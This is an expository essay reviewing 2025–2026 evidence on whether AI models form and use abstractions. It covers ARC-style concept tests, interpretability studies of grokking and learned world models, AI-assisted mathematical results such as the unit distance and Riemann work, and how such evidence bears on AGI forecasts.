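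Another test measured how often models contradict themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. R1 was still about as bad as the other models at using the concepts, so consistency does not guarantee understanding.

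All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, but a similar problem has appeared in newer ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified, and found 69 false ones that every model accepted. One of these, about how computers load pages of memory, left out an essential element. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied that element in its own reasoning but still marked the definition as correct. The marking was careless, but the model evidently knew the concept, since it filled in the missing part.

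### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In a study first posted in October 2025, Beger and colleagues tested three models from the first half of that year: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". For each puzzle, the model had to state its rule in words and produce the output grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. Four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

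The models saw each puzzle in two versions, once as text and once as an image. These are the results at medium reasoning effort, with permission to run Python programs:

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Image: correct grids | Image: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% of them | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% of them | 5.8% | 23.5% |
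| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% of them | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. So o3, when given text, scored slightly higher than people but relied on the intended concepts less often. Many of the unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colours. For example, in a puzzle where people removed the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two.

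The comparison with people is rough. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, and they had no rules for the incorrect ones. People also had no colour numbers to exploit, and Beger and colleagues concede that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from rows of digits. Nobody has tested this.

With images, the grid scores instead underestimated how well the models grasped the concepts. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they had trouble determining the grid's size.

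The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, which is good but indirect evidence that the model used that rule. When some of the puzzles were repeated, a model's rules fell into the same group on all three attempts in only about 55% of cases. This instability fits badly with the formal definition of a potemkin, in which a model has one fixed interpretation of a concept, because a model may use the concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

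### Five uses of one rule

If understanding a rule means being able to use it in several ways, we can test those ways separately. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did this in September with the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the ordinary answer, they asked models for five uses of each rule:

- Definition: write a Python program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
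- Classification: say which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, without a single mistake.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks it.
- Inversion: find an input that would lead to a given output.

They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, that no model could have trained on. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved, with the rate for all five uses that we would expect if success at one use were unrelated to success at the others:

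| Model | Public: ordinary answer | Public: all five uses | Expected if unrelated | New: ordinary answer | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

Much of the drop in success rate from the ordinary answer to all five uses comes from requiring five successes at once. A system that succeeds 85% of the time at each of five unrelated tasks will succeed at all five only 44% of the time. GPT-5.4's success rates for the individual uses ranged from 74% to 85%, not far below its 84% for ordinary answers.

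Beger and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when tested once on each of the five uses of a rule, and in 20.2% when tested five times on a single use. Without the generation task, the figures were almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. So the model seems to have failed mainly because it was unreliable at every use, not because it could use a rule in one way but not in another. However, GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses of these 20 rules once, so the comparison leaves out any rule that it could never use in one of those ways.

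The paper also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another use of the concept wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of these wrong answers is more informative. By the paper's counts for the public puzzles, when GPT-5.4 had written a correct program, it misclassified only 2.8% of the pairs, but 17.7% of the new examples it made up were wrong. A person who could write the program would probably do better, though we don't have the data to be sure.

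The scores on the new puzzles are harder to interpret. Ordinary answers were also much worse there, either because the models had trained on the public puzzles, as Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, or because the new puzzles are more difficult. To check that each puzzle was feasible, the team usually showed it to two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one solved it, but they didn't run a proper human study. We therefore don't know how many people would pass all five uses, one of which requires programming.

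More thinking would probably have raised the scores. The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort, and when they removed Opus 4.6's thinking budget, its score for all five uses of the public rules fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. The models also date from early 2026. GPT-6 Astra later did far better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-3, so the earlier models' failures are weak evidence about the best models at the end of the year.

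PotARCin shows that ordinary scores can rank models wrongly. MiniMax M2.5 gave more correct answers than Kimi K2.5 on the public puzzles, but Kimi passed all five uses nearly twice as often.

### Ten tests of one rule

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply the same rule to several inputs. Its dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs. The study tested only open-weight models. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

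If the model either had a puzzle's whole rule or lacked it entirely, it would have solved all ten inputs or none, and fully solved about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent and equally likely on every input, it would have fully solved only about 1%. The actual figure lies in between, so the model must often have had a partly correct rule or misapplied a correct one. It did best on finding the centre (83%), less well on "inside and outside" (58%), and worst on "same and different" (36%) and counting (33%).

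Too few examples may be part of the problem. When the researchers trained a small network from scratch on the examples alone, it fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and 58.3% with 24. This shows that even a small network can learn many of these rules fairly reliably from a modest amount of data, though the 24-example result is not a fair comparison with Qwen, which saw only three.

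Mondorf and colleagues also studied how Qwen represents the puzzles internally by recording its activity just after it had read the three examples. They then checked how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activity than two with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving, and 64.5% for puzzles that share a concept, such as "inside" or "above". When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, so visual similarity does not explain much of the grouping by operation.

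"Recolour" is itself an abstraction, since it covers puzzles with very different objects and layouts. The model therefore seems to form abstractions but to group the puzzles differently from their designers. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody altered the model's internal activity to see whether its answers would change. The model may not use these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

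### Reading the method from the network

In very small networks, researchers have identified the method a network uses to get its answers and confirmed by intervention that the network uses it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

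The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number into angles, adds the angles for the two numbers a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If c is correct, then a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. If c is off by one, the cosines partly cancel and the score is about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its accuracy.

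The rotation method formed gradually while the network still seemed to be memorising, and the stored answers faded afterwards. This happened only when training included a penalty on large parameters. According to one explanation, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the general method prevails because it is more efficient under this penalty. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) goes further and explains, for two-layer networks, how the frequencies compete within each unit and how the random starting values determine which one dominates. Theorists can therefore explain how training produces a general rule for this one task, which is a small exception to the second premise, that theory neither explains nor guarantees abstraction.

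Even if a network gets every sum right, its answers do not show which method it used. Some networks solve the same task with a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", in which the score also depends on the difference between a and b. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that a common measure of fit cannot distinguish the two algorithms. The rotation method is also very narrow, because it works only for the 113 numbers on that clock.

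*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from 2024. The model uses the same base-ten addition mechanism to work out which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps later, rather than a separate mechanism for each. We would expect this from a system with a concept of addition. The paper proposes that calling a model's success "understanding" means claiming that its inner workings, if we could read them, would justify our trust. By that standard, Block's machine, which looks up every reply, would not understand.

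### Planets without Newton

Sometimes a model answers correctly but its inner workings are disappointing. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should be easy for a system that represents orbits in Newton's terms.

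The model predicted forces poorly. When software searched for a formula to describe the predictions, it found a different absurd law for each sample of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and did not depend on distance. The test may have been somewhat harsh, because a light planet's own mass barely affects its path, so the recorded positions may not have contained enough information to work out the force. The comparison system that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly.

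Models trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. They usually chose legal moves, but when they learned new tasks about the board, they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. That abstraction works well for predicting legal moves, which the models were trained to do, but poorly for judging which player has more pieces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that small changes can produce the missing law. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates and added a little noise in training. Given the previous 100 positions, their transformer encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits. Given only two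 positions, it instead encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999.

A standard approximation shows why this makes sense:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With only two positions, the network has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force, whereas with 100 it can fit an ellipse and follow it, which gave better predictions. Training for accuracy therefore favours fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, and the network learned Newton's law only when the number of positions was restricted. Liu and colleagues knew which restriction to choose because they already knew the law. They also simplified the problem to a single planet around a fixed sun, and they acknowledge that finding the force in the network's activity required knowing what to look for.

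### Whether the abstractions must be humanlike

The network that adds the hours on a clock using cosines is always right, although no person adds them that way. In a task with a definite answer, a system can succeed with abstractions that no person would use, which Nayebi's theorems also allow. Beger and colleagues agree that unfamiliar patterns can be an advantage, for example in research on proteins.

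Whether a rule still works when circumstances change matters more than whether it gave a correct answer. A rule that sorts colours by their number codes fails if someone renumbers the colours, because the numbers were arbitrary. An ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's orbit no longer predicts its path once the spacecraft fires its engine, but Newton's law still applies. Both shortcuts are unreliable because they depend on something that can easily change, and people use rules like that too.

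Humanlike abstractions seem necessary for tasks where people decide what counts as correct. Three examples of a puzzle always fit more than one rule, and the right answer is the one that follows from the rule the designer had in mind. Much ordinary work requires similar guesses. For example, an assistant asked for "more reports like these two" has to guess which similarities matter to the employer. Since general capability means being able to do the tasks that people do, it requires a good sense of which abstractions people would use, though a system could have others too.

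For models up to early 2026, these tests support a moderate version of the third premise, that current AI systems do not form or use abstractions well enough for general intelligence. The models formed abstractions, but used them unreliably and sometimes relied on shortcuts instead. The tests also gave them little chance to correct their mistakes. In PotARCin, each use of a rule was a separate task in a new conversation, so a model that had written a correct program could not run it to check its other answers. GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program for 74% of the public puzzles. If it had been able to run these programs, it could have caught many of its mistakes in classifying pairs and making up examples.

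## Forming new concepts and making discoveries

In the tests described so far, someone had already designed the rule that a system had to find or use, but a discovery may require a concept that nobody has yet. Mathematics has clear examples of applying a concept, combining concepts and forming a new one.

In an interview for Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard needed no calculator to reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million. He applied the concept of oddness to a new case, reasoning that two odd numbers never have an even product.

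In 1946 Paul Erdős combined two ancient ideas, distance from geometry and sums of squares from number theory, to find sets of points in which many pairs are exactly one unit apart. On a grid of whole-number points, any point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The two numbers in each sum can come in either order, and each can be positive or negative. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1.

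Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). None of these four factors breaks down further, so 6 has two different factorizations. Ernst Kummer met the same problem in related number systems in the 1840s, and solved it by forming a new concept. He supposed that there were further "ideal" factors outside the system. In the example above, if p, q and r are ideal factors with 2 = p × p, 3 = q × r, 1 + √−5 = p × q and 1 − √−5 = p × r, then both ways of writing 6 become p × p × q × r.

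Combining old concepts is hard to distinguish from forming new ones, because mathematicians define every new concept in terms of old ones. Kummer's ideal factors count as a new concept because people could later use them as a unit in problems he had never considered.

### Explanations as guesses

The physicist David Deutsch has given the strongest version of the third premise, that current AI systems do not form or use abstractions well enough for general intelligence. He argues that a general intelligence must be able to create new explanations, which cannot be derived from data.

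Deutsch builds on the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Both fit the seasons in Greece, but the myth would work just as well with another god or another grievance, whereas any change to the tilt would spoil the explanation. The tilt explanation also has what Deutsch calls "reach", because it implies that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, although the Greeks had no data about Australia.

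Nobody could have derived the Earth's tilt from a list of warm and cold days, because the list fits many explanations and contains nothing about an axis. Someone had to guess the tilt, then criticise and test the guess. Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, and considers this the property to look for in AGI. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that this ability is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities", so programmers cannot specify it as they specify other features of a program. He thinks the laws of physics imply that machines can have it, but that nobody understands creativity well enough to program it.

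The argument shows convincingly that creating explanations takes more than summarising data, but it does not show that a system trained on data cannot learn to guess and criticise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Creative Blocks*, a commenter objected that creativity must itself involve some form of search, and Deutsch's description of guessing and rejecting sounds a lot like search.

Deutsch has since added the requirement that a system choose its own motivations. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about making such choices, and that no test of a system's outputs can establish that it makes them. A system that solved every problem people gave it would fail this requirement, but it could still do most intellectual work.

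### A test with general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more practical test in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

The cut-off date keeps the answer out of the system's training data. But Einstein already had a lot to work with in 1911. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces and the calculus it needs, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single spacetime. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a falling person feels no gravity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's new idea was that gravity is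 the curvature of spacetime.

Passing the test would be impressive evidence, but failing it would show much less. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed, so the test is relevant only if general capability means matching the best people rather than ordinary ones. A system might also fail because it had too little training data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

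Another objection is that most human discovery is also recombination. Darwin combined Malthus's account of population pressure with what breeders knew about selection. If people rarely form new concepts, a system that only recombines old ones could still do most of what human discoverers do. Dwarkesh Patel put a related problem to Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. More than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not perform tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether such people could create the theory of quantum computing. If they could not, the ability to create any explanation is too strict a requirement for general intelligence. If Deutsch means only that they could in principle, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a machine lacks the same potential.

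### The unit distance problem

In Erdős's shrunken grids of n points, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. This is somewhat more than n, but the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points has essentially more pairs at distance 1.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues explain the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. For some fixed ε above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at distance 1. In their simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it does not shrink as n grows. People substantially improved on the model's result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

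The proof treats the points of Erdős's grid as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős stayed within this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of primes and moved to ever larger number systems, called number fields. The size of a field is its degree, which is 2 for Erdős's grid. A field of degree 2f yields a set of n points, where n is at most A^f, with at least ½ · B^f pairs at distance 1. A and B do not depend on f, and B is larger than A. It follows that

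number of pairs ≥ ½ · n^(log B / log A)

The exponent is above 1 and stays the same however large f becomes.

The model found its proof in a single attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool to improve the write-up. One of the nine, Arul Shankar, notes that most of the model's chain of thought went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model quickly tried ideas from many areas and worked out the crucial one methodically.

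The proof borrowed a great deal from earlier work. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build the endless sequences of fields it needs, and another step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The idea of prime factors in these fields comes from Kummer's ideal factors. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow. Will Sawin explains that people had not tried this because the natural way to generalise the grid keeps one field fixed. Every choice of field then gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggested that a sequence of fields would help.

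The experts found no new concept in the proof. Thomas Bloom says it brings no powerful new geometric tools, and in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Shankar nevertheless credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible because a strategy can be original even if it uses only existing concepts. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts with the right backgrounds would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for it.

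Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much insight a proof requires. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it in time t after receiving a hint of k bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and he thinks a famous proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a related problem would need a much longer list because it introduced several surprising ideas. This suggests that the model succeeded on a problem that suited it. But Gowers saw no obvious sign that it searches for hints less efficiently than people do, and he bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss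 as easy in hindsight.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the map stretches small volumes near a point. If this factor is not zero, the map is reversible near that point, meaning different inputs close to the point give different outputs. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

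On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this counterexample takes minutes, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must be zero, and a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

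Mathematicians later found a reason why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways, depending on which factor was the linear one, so the product does not determine the pair. But if the cubic changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, and we can keep track of which root belonged to the linear factor. So if we fix a scale and require that the two factors share no root, multiplication is reversible near any given pair but not overall. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao does not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this equivalence.

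All the ingredients of this explanation are old. There is little public evidence about how Fable found the map. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and Anthropic says in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that the prompt included encouragement. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes a mathematician who cautioned that it was not a one-line prompt. Mathew told Roytburg that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". On Deutsch's view, the explanation would be the story rather than the formula. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether Fable had the idea about multiplying polynomials.

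### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Let θ be the smallest number that the real part of a zero never exceeds, leaving aside some well-understood "trivial" zeros. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is then wrong by at most roughly x^θ. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½, which would make θ equal to ½. The error for the primes up to 10²⁰ would then be around 10¹⁰ or less. Until October 2026 nobody could rule out that θ is 1, which would make the bound useless.

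In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised the known lower bound on the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that have real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked it to try to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. After its first 650 ideas failed, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and 13 checked the arguments. The successful idea combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000. This process closely resembles the guessing and criticising that Deutsch describes.

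On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that θ is below 1. Experts have since worked through the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is the best evidence for the objection from recombination, because the experts' expectation came before the result and the problem was one of the most important in mathematics.

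In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes the proof, which is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Unlike most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt, this proof took months of work guided by an expert. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

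No readable version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put the written proof at more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts cannot make sense of Alpöge's outline either. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". So nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a new concept.

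In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it does not show that Claude lacked the relevant concepts, because it is possible to understand an idea and still write it down in a way that others can't follow.

These results refute the claim that AI systems cannot make major discoveries. They do not settle whether the systems can form concepts as new as Kummer's, but they show that many discoveries do not require concepts that new.

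### Success where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof checker can quickly reject wrong guesses, and developers can also use it to grade attempts during training. In biology, testing a guess may take months of laboratory work, and in history there may never be enough evidence to settle the question. The results are therefore better evidence about fields with quick tests, such as programming, than about most others.

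Automatic checking does not explain every success. The model that solved the unit distance problem wrote an ordinary proof, which people checked afterwards, so it must have been good at telling promising arguments from bad ones without outside checking. But Wood points out that published successes do not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. In a field without automatic checking, people would have to sort the good ideas from the bad, which could take up much of the time the system saved.

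Checking also has limits within mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is worth having. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, because their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers was more optimistic in May, and guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The autumn proofs do not show which of them is right, because people had posed the problems.

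### Forming theories from observation

Researchers can study concept formation more directly in worlds they build themselves. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called NEO on pairs of observations from before and after a change. In one world, hidden steps moved an object up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid. In another, hidden steps multiplied a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. NEO received no information about what the basic steps were or how many there were, and some steps never occurred alone in training.

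NEO explains the change between two observations as a short program. It picks a symbol from a limited set, a shared network computes what that symbol does to the current state, and the process repeats until the result matches the second observation. The symbols get their meaning only through training.

Baek and colleagues had each system infer a program from one pair and apply it to a different starting point, to test whether the program captured more than that one case. The systems were trained on a third of the possible combinations of up to three steps. The table shows their scores, where 1 is perfect. The longer programs had up to eight steps on the grid and four to six in arithmetic. The comparison system represents each whole change with a single symbol.

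| System | Grid: familiar combinations | Grid: new combinations | Grid: longer programs | Arithmetic: new combinations | Arithmetic: longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per change | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| NEO | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 | 0.345 | 0.038 |
| NEO with search | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.759 | 0.524 |

With search, NEO generated many candidate programs and chose the one that most of its attempts supported. Search helped most with long calculations, such as explaining how 73 became 273,750 (by multiplying by 5 four times, then by 3 and by 2). NEO had evidently learned the basic steps but had trouble combining many of them in one attempt.

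Another comparison system used a list of continuous numbers in place of a symbol. On the familiar grid combinations, it scored 0.975 when reproducing the observed change but only 0.001 from a new starting point. Its description had in effect encoded the answer without explaining the change.

The strength of the preference for short programs also affected how well NEO handled new combinations. A version with room for 36 symbols scored 0.976 on new grid combinations. When the researchers penalized each extra step more heavily, the score fell to 0.160 because NEO started to treat whole combinations as single steps. The shortest explanation of each case therefore did not work best on new cases, as Chollet had argued in 2019.

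NEO formed concepts in a modest sense, because it discovered steps that it had never observed in isolation and reused them in new programs. But the researchers had made sure that the training data contained enough evidence to identify every step, and they had built in the assumption that changes consist of a few reusable operations. Finding those operations is a much smaller achievement than guessing that the Earth is tilted. Baek and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that it covers only small, artificial worlds.

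### Deciding in advance what would count

Baek and colleagues chose their standard, transfer to a new starting point, when they designed the study. Experts made most judgements about the mathematical results after reading the proofs, and nobody had defined beforehand what would count as a new concept. This makes it easy to raise the standard after each success. Jacob Tsimerman writes about the unit distance proof that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

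A few people did commit to criteria earlier. Hassabis described the relativity test in February, but success in mathematics cannot show whether AI passes it. In July, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. The Riemann proof has since far exceeded that length. Buzzard's other criterion, asking good questions, still applies, but there is no method for scoring it. Gowers's hint length would provide a number, but nobody has worked out how to measure it precisely.

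Kummer's example suggests a workable criterion. A system would have formed a new concept if it introduced a notion that nobody had used before, its proof would be much longer without that notion, and others then used the notion on problems that had played no part in its creation. The unit distance proof does not meet this criterion, because all its notions were already in the literature. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a closer candidate, in which ChatGPT applied a formula from related parts of mathematics to a question where nobody had thought to use it. Tao said that this had led to "a new way to think about large numbers", and that its long-term significance was still unclear. The formula was well known, so the new concept, if there is one, may be partly the work of the people who interpreted the proof.

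The Riemann proof is easier to examine for new concepts than its length suggests, because Lean code spells out every definition. Researchers could search for definitions that large parts of the proof depend on and that match nothing in the literature, then see whether any of them help with other problems. This criterion came after most of the results of 2026, so a fairer test would apply it to later proofs, with judges who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote them.

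## From missing abstraction to forecasts of general capability

Even if all three premises are true and current systems lack the abstractions that general intelligence requires, general capability could still be close, because somebody might find what is missing next year. A forecast that it is far off therefore relies on an unstated premise that the missing abstractions will take a long time to find, and tests of today's models provide little evidence about that.

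A simple formula keeps the two questions apart. Let p be the chance that current methods, refined and scaled up, are enough for general capability. Let a be the chance that it arrives within five years if they are enough, and b the chance that it does if they are not. Then

chance of arrival within five years = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Some invented numbers illustrate how it works:

| View | p | a | b | Chance within five years |
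|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on current methods | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Doubtful about current methods | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Equally doubtful, but AI speeds up the search for new ones | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 56% |

Evidence that models are bad at abstraction mainly lowers p. In the table, a large drop in p, from 0.5 to 0.2, lowers the forecast by 18 points. Raising b more than offsets this, so the forecaster in the last row, who doubts current methods, expects general capability sooner than one who gives them an even chance. If p is 0, the forecast equals b, and evidence about today's models matters only if it helps to estimate how hard the missing ingredient is to find.

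Some forecasts require an extremely low b. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* argues that large language models will not scale to AGI, and it puts the chance of near-term AGI below the chance that Jill Stein will win the 2028 US presidential election for the Green Party. If Stein's chance is one in a thousand, b has to be below one in a thousand even when p is 0. This requires near certainty that nobody will find a better method and build on it in time, which doubts about language models can't justify by themselves.

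### Forecasters who think something is missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT online) argues for the hidden premise directly. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he defines AGI as something that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results. He thinks language models have fixed, partial concepts, which they can combine in new ways but which don't grow or change to fit a new context. He also thinks the models need far more data than people do to acquire these concepts.

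Benson-Tilsen also explains why the models can seem to understand more than they do. A person who talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise the same structure elsewhere and predict what happens if one of its properties changes. He says that we can't infer these abilities when a language model talks sensibly, because developers optimise the models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by the data.

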